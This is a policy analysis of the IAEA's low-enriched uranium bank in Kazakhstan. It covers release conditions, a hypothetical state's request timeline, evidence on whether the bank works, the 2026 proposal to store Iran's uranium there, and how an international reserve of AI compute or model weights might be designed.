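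## Releasing the fuel: who qualifies, who decides and how long it takes

Before any cylinder can leave Oskemen, the Director General has to decide that the state asking for it qualifies. The Board set the conditions in late 2010 in a proposal of 26 November (GOV/2010/67) and a resolution of 3 December (GOV/2010/70). Lewis (2011), in *IAEA Fuel Bank*, posted copies of both documents. The IAEA now lists five conditions:

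- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant by affecting its availability or transfer.
- The state cannot get LEU on the commercial market, from another state or by any other such means.
- The IAEA's latest annual safeguards report found that the state had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
- The Board is not considering any issue about safeguards in that state.
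- The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which will also cover the LEU it receives from the bank.

A state that meets all five must then sign a supply agreement and pay the full cost of restocking the bank. Ulba prepares the cylinders for shipment only after the state has done both.

ElBaradei's 2009 draft would have admitted more states than the final text does. Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, pointed out in *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* (2009) that the draft let in nuclear-weapon states and states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as long as safeguards covered the bank's own uranium. The final text requires a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which excludes India, Pakistan and Israel. It also excludes the five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, because they choose which of their facilities to open to safeguards.

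The condition on disrupted supply seems to have become broader since the 2009 draft, which covered only disruptions "not related to technical or commercial considerations". The IAEA's list has no such exclusion, so a war that closed a shipping route or a fire at an enrichment plant might count as well as an embargo. A power company that lost its supply only because it had failed to pay would still struggle to show that its circumstances were exceptional.

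### What the Director General has to find out

A clerk could check the three safeguards conditions in an afternoon by looking up the buyer's safeguards agreement, the annual report and the Board's agenda. It takes judgement to decide whether exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply and whether anyone else will sell.

If a supplier stops its deliveries, its government may say the buyer has not paid, while the buyer says it is the victim of an embargo. Goldschmidt doubted that the Director General could settle such a dispute, because the IAEA does not know what fuel contracts contain and is not competent to rule on them. The contracts usually leave these disputes to three arbitrators, who can take months or years.

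The rules for the Angarsk reserve suggest a quicker way. According to Khlopkov's chapter in Yudin, a state there needs only prima facie evidence of a disruption, meaning evidence that is good enough unless someone rebuts it, provided there is no clear information to the contrary. Khlopkov also writes that the bank reused Angarsk's eligibility criteria, so the Director General may well apply the same test. A letter revoking an export licence would probably be enough. But a government that wanted to keep the buyer short of fuel could produce unpaid invoices, and the Director General would have to decide whether they were clear information to the contrary.

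Proving that nobody will sell is harder still. Rauf lists commercial enrichers in China, France, Russia and the United States, as well as Urenco, so a state could write to every large producer in a day. But traders and other power companies also hold uranium, and the phrase "any other such means" has no obvious limit.

A seller might also make a poor offer instead of refusing, such as delivery in two years or a price three times the market rate. The IAEA's list does not specify whether the state would have to accept. The IAEA's requirement that the bank not distort the commercial market favours a strict reading, under which a state that had been offered fuel, even at a high price, would not qualify.

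The other reserves add to the problem because Angarsk and the American Assured Fuel Supply could both count as ways of getting LEU, and a strict official might tell a state to try them first. Each scheme is meant to be a backup, and a state could lose months going from one to the next.

The IAEA could shorten the search by inviting offers for a fixed period, say 30 days. If nobody offered to deliver enough LEU by the date the plant needed it, at a price within a set margin of the market rate, the state would have met the condition. The Board would need to choose the margin before any government knew which buyer would benefit.

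The list also sets no deadline for the Director General's decision and mentions no appeal. A Director General who wanted to avoid a quarrel with a powerful government could stall a request by asking the applicant for more evidence instead of refusing it.

### What the buyer signs

The supply agreement follows a model that the Board has already approved, so the two sides don't have to negotiate every term while a reactor runs low on fuel. Rauf dates the approval to December 2009, a year before the Board approved the bank. He may have the year wrong or be thinking of the similar model for Angarsk, which the Board approved in November 2009.

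According to Rauf's summary, the buyer accepts these terms:

- Use. The LEU may become fuel only for the plant that lost its supply, and it must stay at that plant unless the state and the IAEA agree on another location.
- Enrichment and transfer. The state may not enrich the LEU further, pass it on or re-export it without the IAEA's agreement.
- Used fuel. The state may store or reprocess it only on conditions, and in facilities, that it has agreed with the IAEA.
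- Military purposes. The state may not use the LEU for weapons, for research on weapons or to further any other military purpose.
- Safety and security. The state must follow the IAEA's safety standards, both in handling the LEU and in running the power plant, and must protect the material adequately against theft and sabotage.
- Liability. The state is liable for nuclear damage from the moment the LEU leaves the bank and must shield the IAEA from claims. If an international liability convention applies, its rules take precedence.
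- Breaches. The IAEA has its full safeguards rights over the LEU, and its procedure for reporting violations to the UN Security Council applies to any breach of the agreement.

The restriction on used fuel probably matters most for preventing weapons. A reactor turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, which makes up about 1% of the used fuel. The fuel removed in one refuelling of a large reactor would contain roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium, and the IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. The plutonium stays in the highly radioactive used fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it. The agreement covers this plutonium and any further nuclear material the state produces with it, so the state's obligations last long after the reactor has used the fuel.

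The clause on breaches covers the whole agreement, so the Board could in theory report a state to the Security Council for running its power plant badly. The IAEA's statute also lets the Board demand the material back if a state does not correct a breach. That threat is realistic while the uranium is still in cylinders, but much less so once it is inside a reactor.

Goldschmidt found it "remarkable" that safety and security were not among the conditions for receiving fuel. The supply agreement partly addresses this concern, but it covers only the state's future conduct. The IAEA's conditions do not require the Director General to check that the plant is safe before releasing the LEU. A safety test would have closed that gap, but would also have given a buyer's opponents another ground for objecting.

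### One request from start to finish

Arland, a hypothetical state, has a single 1,000-megawatt reactor, which it refuels once a year. It buys LEU from one foreign supplier, and a company in another country makes the LEU into fuel. During a border dispute, the supplier's government revokes the export licence.

Arland first has to work out how much LEU to ask for. An IAEA memo quoted by Horner puts a full core at 60 to 80 tonnes, and a refuelling replaces about a third of that, or 20 to 27 tonnes. The bank's 90 tonnes are usually said to be enough to refuel a reactor three times, which implies 30 tonnes per refuelling. Khlopkov's figure of 100,000 to 120,000 SWU per refuelling implies only 13 to 15 tonnes of the 4.95% grade. Arland asks for 24 tonnes of that grade, which fills 16 cylinders.

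This would cost about €103 million at the end-2024 market price. Arland has to pay before the cylinders leave, and probably before the IAEA has bought the replacement, so the two sides must estimate what restocking will cost. Angarsk avoids this by charging an average of published spot prices.

Arland writes to the enrichment companies and friendly governments. It sends their refusals to the Director General, along with the letter revoking the licence. IAEA staff check the safeguards conditions, the Director General informs the Board and approves the request, and Arland signs and pays.

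The IAEA must also give Kazakhstan two notices under Article VI of the host-state agreement, which Kazakhstan published with its ratification law. At least 90 calendar days before the export, the agency must send a list of the goods in Russian, with exact names and six-digit customs codes. At least 30 days before, it must say how the goods will travel and where they will leave the country. Article VI has no shorter period for emergencies, and Kazakhstan's duty to complete export procedures as quickly as possible does not override these notices.

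Article VI requires the list to describe the goods but does not mention the buyer. The IAEA could therefore send the list on the day Arland applied, and most of the 90-day notice period would pass while the Director General considered the request. If the IAEA waited until Arland had paid, the notice period would delay delivery by three months.

The fabricator needs to know exactly what it is getting, so before shipment Ulba may have to heat the cylinders until the UF6 melts and mixes. A small sample then represents the whole contents. The cylinders then leave by train. Their journey would be roughly the reverse of Orano's delivery, which took over four weeks.

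The bank's part ends there, and the fabricator has to turn the UF6 into fuel. Arland is lucky that its fabricator already knows the design, but the fabricator also needs free capacity, and its government must license the import of the UF6 and the export of the finished fuel. Arland could pay €103 million and then find that the fabricator has no capacity or that the government refuses a license.

If the supplier that cut Arland off had also made its fuel assemblies, Arland would be in a much worse position. A new fabricator would have to design assemblies for the reactor, test them and get a licence, and the bank could do nothing to speed that up. Ukraine started testing assemblies from the American company Westinghouse in a Russian-designed reactor in 2005 and took about five years to reach a regular refuelling with them.

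The table gives rough estimates for a request that goes smoothly and one that meets delays at every stage. Both assume that a suitable fabricator is available. Only the length of the export notice comes from the treaty.

| Stage | Smooth request | Slow request |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for another seller | 1 month | 6 months |
| Director General's decision | 1 month | 3 months |
| Supply agreement and payment | 1 month | 3 months |
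| Export notice still to run | 1 month | 3 months |
| Transport to the fabricator | 2 months | 3 months |
| Fabrication and delivery to the reactor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Total | 12 months | 30 months |

Whether a year is soon enough depends on Arland's fuel stock. Some operators hold little more than the fuel for the next refuelling, while others keep one or more spare sets of finished assemblies. If Arland lost its supplier just after refuelling and had no spare fuel, a smooth request would bring new fuel just in time, but a slow one would leave the reactor idle for 18 months. One spare set would cut the idle time to six months, and two would keep the reactor running throughout the delay.

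The bank is therefore most useful to a state that already has some fuel in reserve. Such a state could also work out a draft supply agreement with the IAEA in advance and pay a fabricator to keep capacity available. Fabrication takes half the total time even when everything goes smoothly, so arranging it early would probably save more time than shortening the export notice.

### How other governments could block a request

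The Board does not vote on each release. The Director General only has to keep it informed, as Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* reported about the Angarsk reserve.

But Board members could also intervene through the condition on open safeguards issues. The government that cut off Arland might have a seat on the Board, where it would hear about the request and could raise a question about equipment that Arland imported years ago. Arland would not qualify while the Board was considering that question.

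Harvey answers that the Board could reject a spurious accusation by majority vote. This would protect Arland if 18 of the 35 members were willing to do so. But the Board usually meets only about five times a year, and cautious governments might want to hear from the inspectors first, so even an accusation that was eventually rejected could delay Arland by several months. A minor but genuine problem, such as a late declaration, might cause a longer delay, because the Board could not honestly dismiss it.

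The Board could reduce this risk by deciding that a safeguards issue blocks a release only if a majority has voted to take it up. The accuser would then need 18 votes before a delay could begin, whereas under the present wording the buyer may need 18 votes to end it.

Goldschmidt worried about the opposite mistake, supplying a state that should not qualify. Suppose inspectors find nuclear material that a state never declared, and the state then puts it under safeguards. The IAEA can still state in its annual report that the state has diverted no declared material. Under the 2009 draft, that state could have received fuel as long as the Board had no specific report on it, even if the inspectors still had questions. The present condition is broader because it covers any issue, but it still blocks supply only if the matter has reached the Board.

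The annual report is also somewhat out of date by the time anyone uses it, because it covers a calendar year and usually reaches the Board around the middle of the next one. A request made just before a new report came out would rely on a conclusion about a period that had ended more than 16 months earlier.

Goldschmidt wanted the IAEA's staff to confirm that they had no sign of undeclared material or activities, and he would have preferred to require the Additional Protocol as well. Russia had come close to requiring it in its paper of 6 May 2009 on the Angarsk reserve, where it called for a conclusion that all of a state's nuclear material was accounted for. Goldschmidt thought this implied a protocol. ElBaradei's report of 21 May on the same plan omitted this condition.

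Goldschmidt's stricter tests would make it harder for a state with a hidden programme to get fuel. They would also let unproven suspicions block a request, perhaps based on intelligence that the IAEA could not show the buyer. An honest state can answer a public accusation before the Board, but it can do little if nobody will explain why it is under suspicion. The Board's less demanding conditions are probably better for a reserve meant to reassure buyers, especially as safeguards continue to apply to the fuel after delivery.

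### Whether a state under suspicion could rely on the bank

Harvey argues that the bank offers real assurance because a neutral official judges each request against criteria known in advance. This works well for an unpopular government with a clean safeguards record, because none of the five conditions concerns its elections, alliances or treatment of its citizens. A Director General who refused its request would have to say which condition it had failed, whereas officials deciding on requests to the American reserve can weigh other government interests.

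The argument is weaker when several states need fuel at once. The conditions determine which states qualify but do not rank them. If one large supplier stopped exporting, the bank's 63 tonnes of the richer grade would cover two requests like Arland's and leave 15 tonnes. A third state might meet every condition and still get too little, and the Director General would have no published rule for choosing among the three. The Board could adopt one now, such as giving priority to the plant that will run out of fuel soonest.

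Harvey also concedes that a state the IAEA has criticised, such as Iran, may not see the agency or its Director General as objective. Such a state could point out that the Board appoints the Director General, with the General Conference's approval, and also decides which safeguards issues stay open.

The conditions for releasing fuel exclude a state under safeguards investigation, however neutral the Director General is. The Board has had open questions about Iran's compliance with safeguards for most of the period since 2003, and it found Iran in breach of its obligations in 2005 and again in June 2025. For most of that time, the Director General would have had to refuse an Iranian request.

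Other governments would probably not have approved a bank that supplied such a state, and with good reason. But the exclusion means that the bank protects a buyer from its suppliers' politics and not from a hostile majority on the Board. A government that expects to come under suspicion can therefore still argue that it needs its own enrichment plant, though building one may attract that suspicion. If it only wants to keep its reactor running, it could instead buy several years' worth of finished fuel while companies are still willing to sell.

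## Judging whether the bank works

No state is known to have asked for the bank's fuel, so nobody can judge the bank by a completed delivery. Its performance has to be checked separately on whether the fuel is safe and ready to ship, whether it has replaced a supply that a state lost, and whether it has kept any state from building an enrichment plant. The bank could do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, it could discourage a state from building an enrichment plant without ever shipping any fuel.

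The evidence on safety is fairly good. Ulba has recertified the cylinders, and the IAEA's 2025 mission found no serious fault. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, toured the store in April 2023 and thanked Kazakhstan for hosting it "generously and professionally", as World Nuclear News reported. In December 2025 he praised the bank's successful operation, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and the IAEA Reaffirm Commitment to Further Strengthening Multifaceted Cooperation*. Praise for a host country is expected, so it adds little to the inspection results, but it suggests that the IAEA has no serious complaint.

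The bank's readiness to ship fuel is much less certain because it has received cylinders but never sent any out. The IAEA could learn a good deal from a mock request, in which a member state applies for fuel and the agency, Kazakhstan, the carriers and a fabricator prepare all the documents without moving any uranium.

### No known requests since 2019

Ulba said on 21 August, in 2025 or earlier, that nobody had requested fuel since the bank filled up in December 2019. The Astana Times took the statement from the Kazinform news agency and gave no year. There appears to be no later statement, but accounts from 2026 are consistent with it. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Offers the IAEA a Practical Option on Iran* (2026) still put the stock at 90 tonnes in May. In September a Kazakh official told the IAEA's General Conference that the bank was part of his country's contribution to fuel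 security. *Kazakhstan Highlights New Stage of Nuclear Development at IAEA Conference* (Kemelova, 2026) describes his speech and mentions no delivery. The official would probably have mentioned a first delivery, since it would have been excellent publicity.

The bank has gone seven years without a request, which is weak evidence about whether states rarely need it or never do. Suppose that, once every 20 years on average, a state somewhere in the world loses its fuel supply, cannot replace it and meets the bank's conditions. If these events are independent, the chance of seeing none in seven years is e^(−7/20), or about 70%. At one every ten years, the chance is still about 50%.

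The bank might also prevent requests by discouraging cut-offs, since a government gains less from withholding fuel if the buyer can get it from Oskemen. But there would also be no requests if states that had lost their supply thought the bank was too slow or too small to help. Buyers' plans would be better evidence that someone relied on the bank. For example, a power company might keep less spare fuel because of it, or a country building its first reactor might include it in its fuel strategy. The IAEA could ask its members about such plans.

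### Ritch's objection

John Ritch, a former US ambassador to the IAEA, doubted that the bank would ever have a customer. At the time he headed the World Nuclear Association, the industry body that publishes World Nuclear News. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* (2010), he said nobody had yet explained how the bank would be used. For that to happen, governments would have to deny fuel to a country that was meeting its commitments, and the country would then have to turn to "the same governments to supply the fuel through the IAEA".

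The usual reply to Ritch's objection is that the IAEA already owns the fuel. Catherine Ashton, then the European Union's foreign policy chief, called the bank the first such scheme "under direct control of the IAEA". A government that refuses to sell to a state next year cannot take back cylinders that the IAEA bought in 2019. The objection is much stronger against a virtual reserve, where governments keep the uranium and promise to hand it over later.

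Even though the IAEA owns the uranium, Russia or China could still hold up its transit, and the fabricator's government could withhold a licence. After a release, the IAEA also has to buy replacement uranium from the same few enrichers, whose governments might agree only if the agency promised not to pass it to the state they had refused to supply. The reply to Ritch is therefore strongest for the first one or two requests, which could use up most of the richer grade.

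The other half of his objection, that governments would not refuse a country in good standing, is harder to answer. Something close to such a refusal happened in 1977, when Canada stopped uranium shipments to the European Community and Japan until they accepted stricter safeguards terms, although neither had broken its existing agreements. But Canada acted alone, so the customers could still look for uranium elsewhere.

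To qualify for the bank, a state would have to be unable to buy from any other seller while the Board had no open question about its safeguards. The governments behind the main enrichers include those of Britain, China, France and Russia, which agree on very little. If they all refused the same buyer, it would most likely be because they suspected it of having a weapons programme. The Board would probably be examining that suspicion too, which would disqualify the buyer.

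A country is more likely to need the bank because of a shortage than because of a boycott. Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity. If its exports stopped suddenly, the other enrichers would serve customers with long-term contracts first, and a small country with one reactor might find that they had all sold out. No government would have refused it for political reasons, so Ritch's puzzle would not arise, and the IAEA's stock could keep the reactor running.

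The bank holds enough fuel for three reloads at most, less than 1% of the about 380 that the market supplied in 2015. It can help one buyer that cannot get fuel elsewhere, but a shortage serious enough to exhaust the market would probably affect many more.

### The break with Russian fuel since 2022

The bank came closest to a real test after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine and five European Union countries ran Russian-designed reactors and bought most or all of their finished fuel from Russia. All six have since turned to Western manufacturers, though some still buy from Russia.

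| Country | New supplier | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Westinghouse | Stopped buying Russian fuel in 2022; loaded the first Westinghouse fuel for its smaller reactors in 2023 |
| Finland | Westinghouse | Signed in 2022 for the Loviisa plant; loaded the first new fuel in 2024 |
| Bulgaria | Westinghouse and Framatome | Signed in 2022 for its two reactors; one began switching to Westinghouse fuel in 2024 |
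| Czech Republic | Westinghouse and Framatome | Signed in 2022 for the Temelín plant and in 2023 for Dukovany |
| Slovakia | Westinghouse | Signed in 2023 while still using Russian fuel |
| Hungary | Westinghouse and Framatome | Signed with new suppliers while keeping its Russian contract |

None of these buyers needed the bank, mainly because Russia had not cut them off. The European Union left nuclear fuel out of its 2022 sanctions. When the war closed the rail route through Ukraine, Slovakia and Hungary had Russian fuel flown in. Buyers who wanted to stop using Russian fuel could rely on existing stocks and contracts while they arranged other supplies.

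They could also buy enriched uranium commercially, so they would not have met the bank's requirement that a state has nowhere else to buy it. In Ukraine's case, the Canadian company Cameco agreed in 2023 to supply natural uranium as UF6, which Urenco enriches and Westinghouse makes into fuel. A delivery from Oskemen would have been an odd alternative for Ukraine, since the route the IAEA has used runs through Russia.

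These countries lacked a second manufacturer of fuel assemblies that fitted their reactors. Even Ukraine, which had tested Westinghouse assemblies long before the war, had to restrict their use in 2012 after finding damaged ones. Westinghouse had also supplied Loviisa and Temelín in the 2000s, so it had earlier designs to work from. The bank's UF6 would not have shortened the work of designing and testing new assemblies. The six countries' reactors belong to two main families, so a shared stock of finished assemblies would probably have helped them more than 90 tonnes of UF6.

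Russia came closer to a deliberate cut-off in November 2024, when it restricted exports of enriched uranium to the United States, though it still licensed some shipments. American power companies could not have used the bank, because its conditions exclude the five recognised nuclear powers.

The market coped well with all this, which supports Ritch's view. But it had time to adjust, and most buyers chose when to leave. The test would be much harder if a small state with no spare fuel lost its only supplier overnight, which has not happened since the bank opened.

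### Whether the bank has discouraged enrichment

No government appears to have publicly cited the bank as its reason for not having an enrichment plant. The closest case seems to be the United Arab Emirates, which gave $10 million to the bank and has renounced enrichment, but it announced that policy in April 2008, four months before its pledge and more than two years before the Board approved the bank. It then made the commitment binding in a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, and access to American technology was probably a much stronger motive than the bank.

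Several other states have kept or pursued enrichment since the Board's vote:

- Brazil and Argentina, which abstained in that vote, have kept their own enrichment programmes, and Brazil has added centrifuges.
- Saudi Arabia's energy minister said in January 2025 that the kingdom would enrich uranium and sell it. The country has no nuclear power plant, so it has no fuel supply for the bank to replace.
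- South Korea won American support in November 2025 for a process leading to civilian enrichment. It has about 26 reactors, and the bank's three reloads would cover only a fraction of their needs for one year.
- Iran was already enriching when the Board voted, in defiance of UN sanctions, and it carried on.

Iran once justified enrichment by the risk that its fuel supply would be cut off, but it has since given reasons the bank could not address. In November 2026 its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said the country needed enriched material to design nuclear-powered ships and submarines, according to The Korea Times' *Iran will not allow enriched nuclear material to leave the country* (2026). The bank sells fuel only for power plants and forbids any military use.

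Even the host has kept open the option of enriching uranium. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), an American think tank, noted that Kazakhstan supported the right to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes while it was offering to host the bank. Kazakhstan is now preparing to build its own power reactors. Rosatom signed a contract for two of them in September 2026, and the first is due to start in 2034, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan aims for 100-year uranium reserve* (2026).

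Kazakhstan does not plan to rely on the bank to fuel them. Its strategy calls for a national reserve of at least 150,000 tonnes of uranium by 2050. Most of this may stay in the ground, but the head of its atomic energy agency said the reserve would also include stocks of natural uranium and ready-to-use fuel. He did not list an enrichment plant as part of it. The bank's sponsors would want a worried government to choose this kind of stockpile over centrifuges, though nothing suggests that the bank inspired it. The reserve might also make the bank safer, because a host with its own finished fuel would have less reason to hold on to the IAEA's uranium in a crisis.

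The bank may still have had some effect on enrichment. Governments rarely announce plants they have decided not to build, and a minister might have dropped a study without telling anyone why. The bank has also been open only since 2019, and few states consider building an enrichment plant in any seven-year period. But its sponsors promised fewer enrichment plants, and so far they cannot point to one that the bank prevented.

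### The proposal to store Iran's uranium

In 2026 governments discussed storing Iran's roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% in Kazakhstan. Karimova reports in *Iran’s nuclear material to be stored in Kazakh LEU bank* that Kazakhstan's foreign minister had already named the planned bank as a possible store for Iran's excess nuclear material in August 2015, on the day Kazakhstan signed the host-state agreement. That December Iran sent its low-enriched uranium to Russia instead. According to The Times of Central Asia, Kazakhstan's role under the nuclear deal was to supply Iran with 60 tonnes of natural uranium.

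On 11 May 2026, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told Brazil's foreign minister that Kazakhstan was ready to help resolve the Iranian issue as a gesture of goodwill. The offer was cautious, conditional on the relevant international agreements and on the matter reaching a practical phase, according to the presidential office's statement *President of Kazakhstan receives Brazilian Foreign Minister Mauro Vieira* (Akorda, 2026). Tokayev repeated it to Grossi in Astana on 26 May. Grossi supported the offer and said Kazakhstan had the political authority and infrastructure to carry out an agreement, according to Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan and IAEA speak the same language on nuclear safety, Tokayev says*.

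Neither official account of these meetings mentions storing the uranium. But in a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 May, Grossi said Kazakhstan was willing to take the stockpile. Referring to the bank, he said, "we have a place where this could be stored safely", according to IntelliNews' *Will US take up Kazakhstan’s offer to host Iran’s uranium stockpile?*. He thought both Washington and Tehran might accept the arrangement.

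The bank's present agreement limits it to uranium enriched up to 4.95%, so it could not take Iran's material, which is about twelve times richer in U-235. The bank's large cylinders would also be unsafe for this material, because so much U-235 packed together could start a chain reaction.

Diluting the uranium first would solve only part of the problem. The amount of product depends on the enrichment of Iran's uranium (60%), the natural uranium mixed into it (0.711%) and the mixture (4.95%):

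440 kg × (60 − 0.711) / (4.95 − 0.711) ≈ 6,150 kg

The uranium from Iran would fill about four cylinders of the bank's type, but the agreement allows only 60, and all 60 are full. The IAEA would have to change the agreement or release some of its own stock to make room. It would also have to own the uranium before adding it to the bank, so Iran would have to sell it or give it away.

Iran has not agreed to any transfer. Two senior Iranian sources said in May that the Supreme Leader had ordered the uranium to stay in the country, The Korea Times reported. Rezaei said in November that Iran would not remove "a single atom" of it and had told Moscow so, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Later that month, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said Iran would negotiate over its stockpile of 60%-enriched uranium but would not send it abroad.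 The talks had stalled by then, and Washington was demanding written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stockpile, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*.

Even with Iran's consent, nobody could move the uranium until inspectors had found it. In mid-November, the IAEA still did not know where it was, according to *IAEA* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report about the IAEA's findings.

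Iran has refused Russia as well, so its refusal is not a verdict on Kazakhstan. Still, *The Kazakh route for negotiations on Iranian uranium* (Rozanskij, 2026) suggests why Kazakhstan would be a hard choice for Tehran. It cites Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, who considers trust a bigger obstacle than logistics. Iran would want its uranium back if a deal collapsed, and Rozanskij writes that only Russia and China could guarantee its return. However, Antena 3's *FT* reported that President Donald Trump had said he would not be comfortable with either of them taking it. Kazakhstan may suit Washington partly because it would find it harder to return the uranium against American wishes, which would give Iran a good reason to refuse.

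Grossi's support is good evidence that the IAEA trusts Kazakhstan to keep nuclear material safe, but a state buying from the bank needs to trust Kazakhstan to let fuel leave when a powerful government wants it to stay. The Iranian proposal never got far enough to test that. Kazakhstan said it would help only once all the governments concerned had agreed, whereas a buyer might need its help because Russia or China had not agreed.

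## Deciding what an AI reserve would hold and when it would release it

Researchers have suggested the fuel bank as a model for sharing AI, but only briefly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it. The paper listed the fuel bank among the bodies the Collaborative could learn from, along with Gavi, which helps poor countries obtain vaccines. The Collaborative would be more like Gavi, because it would routinely serve countries the market neglects, while the fuel bank is kept for emergencies.

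Ho and colleagues also suggested offering access to countries that accept rules on AI, such as limits on its military use. Belfield (2024) went further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposing that only countries under the safeguards of a new international agency should be able to import the most advanced chips. Developing countries opposed such conditions when the fuel bank was under discussion, and the Board approved the bank only without those conditions.

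The nuclear comparison has many critics, who object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it and that it is hard to detect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the comparison, including one by Sastry and colleagues (2024) that treats chips somewhat as arms controllers treat fissile material. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful when it shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

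The most important question for a reserve is how easily someone can cut off the supply. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, and that compute comes closest. But Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Having so few suppliers makes a reserve more useful to buyers but also harder to stock, since one or two governments could prevent it from buying chips.

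More recent proposals address parts of the problem. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) asks the G7 countries for "enforceable guarantees" of lasting access to compute and models, but the short paper does not specify who would hold the compute or decide when to release it. A commentary in Fortune (2025) suggests national "strategic compute reserves" like the American oil reserve. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their compute and build their own models.

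Nobody appears to have published a plan for a stock of compute or models that an international body would own, keep on one state's territory and release under rules fixed in advance. Anyone designing such a reserve therefore has to work out its contents, cost and rules from the bank's experience.

### Who has lost access so far

The clearest case came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

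Customers had no way around the order. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses stopped in the middle of tasks, and that government users in allied countries lost access and had no remedy under their contracts. Customers who used the models through large cloud companies lost access at the same time, because the order bound the developer.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, the more specialised model. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 had been unavailable for about 19 days.

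Governments have withheld chips for much longer. The United States tightened its controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022 and has kept some restrictions since. In January 2025 it announced limits on the computing power that most other countries could import, with exceptions for 18 close allies. A new administration withdrew the plan in May, before its main obligations took effect, so most countries have faced only the threat of a US-imposed chip shortage.

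A reserve should not help everyone who loses access to AI. The table separates political decisions from commercial and safety decisions.

| Why the state lacks access | Example | Should the reserve help? |
|---|---|---|
| A government cuts off foreigners or a particular country | The June 2026 order | Yes, if the state meets the other conditions |
| A developer releases a new model only to selected users | Another American developer did this on 26 June 2026, at its government's request | No, because the state has not lost anything it was using |
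| A developer goes bankrupt or leaves the country | Woodward and Rogoyski consider this possible because AI companies depend so heavily on outside money | Only if no other company can replace the service |
| A developer withdraws a faulty model from everyone | A hypothetical recall | With a different model, if no other company can replace the service |
| The customer has not paid or has broken the terms of use | An ordinary contract dispute | No |

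The June order fits two of these rows. Washington acted after researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safety restrictions that gave users access to dangerous hacking abilities. That is a safety reason, but the order distinguished between people by nationality. The Director General of an AI reserve would have had little evidence of Washington's motive. A senior Commerce Department official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

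The reserve could look at what the order does instead of judging the government's motives. If the order ends a service that a state was already using, and treats users differently because of their nationality, the state has lost its supply for a political reason, even if the government had other reasons too. The reserve should then offer a different model that the order does not cover, because supplying the same one would undo a precaution that might be justified.

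The June 2026 order named only Mythos and Fable, so customers could still easily buy other models from Anthropic and its competitors, or download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. A reserve that followed the bank's strict rule of supplying only those with no other source would probably have refused every request. The order shows how suddenly a government can cut off a service, but no state is known to have been left without any usable model.

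### Chips, running time or a copy of the model

An AI reserve could hold three quite different things:

- Idle chips. The international body buys chips, installs them in a data centre and runs them only in an emergency.
- Guaranteed running time. A data-centre company accepts a yearly fee and promises to make room for the reserve's users when the Director General asks.
- Deposited weights. A developer gives the reserve a copy of its model, to be run if the developer can no longer serve a member state.

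Weights are the easiest to store. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary disks. Running the model is much harder. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A state with the weights but no chips could not run the model, just as a power company with UF6 but no fabricator could not fuel its reactor.

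Idle chips have the opposite problem, because they need a model to run. The reserve could download open weights in advance and keep its copy even if distribution were later restricted. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states do this themselves, with enough chips to run the models they store. They warn against relying on downloads in a crisis. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models, and China could decide not to let its companies release future models abroad.

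A closed model, whose weights its developer does not publish, would be worth more to the reserve and much harder to get. The weights are the product of an enormous investment, and a single theft would give the thief a permanent copy. According to Belfield, none of the developers in 2024 met the security standard for probably stopping a criminal gang or a dishonest employee, let alone a state. The developer's government would also have to permit the export, and it might demand the right to approve each release. If the reserve accepted that condition, a government that had cut off a state's access to the model could also stop the reserve from releasing its copy to that state.

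Guaranteed running time avoids the purchase, but it is only a promise, like the "virtual" fuel reserve in ElBaradei's 2007 framework. If an American cloud company promised time on its machines, the US government could still order it not to serve the state that needed it. A promise from a company in a country that does not develop the leading models would be more reliable if the company ran open-weight models, although its own government could still stop it.

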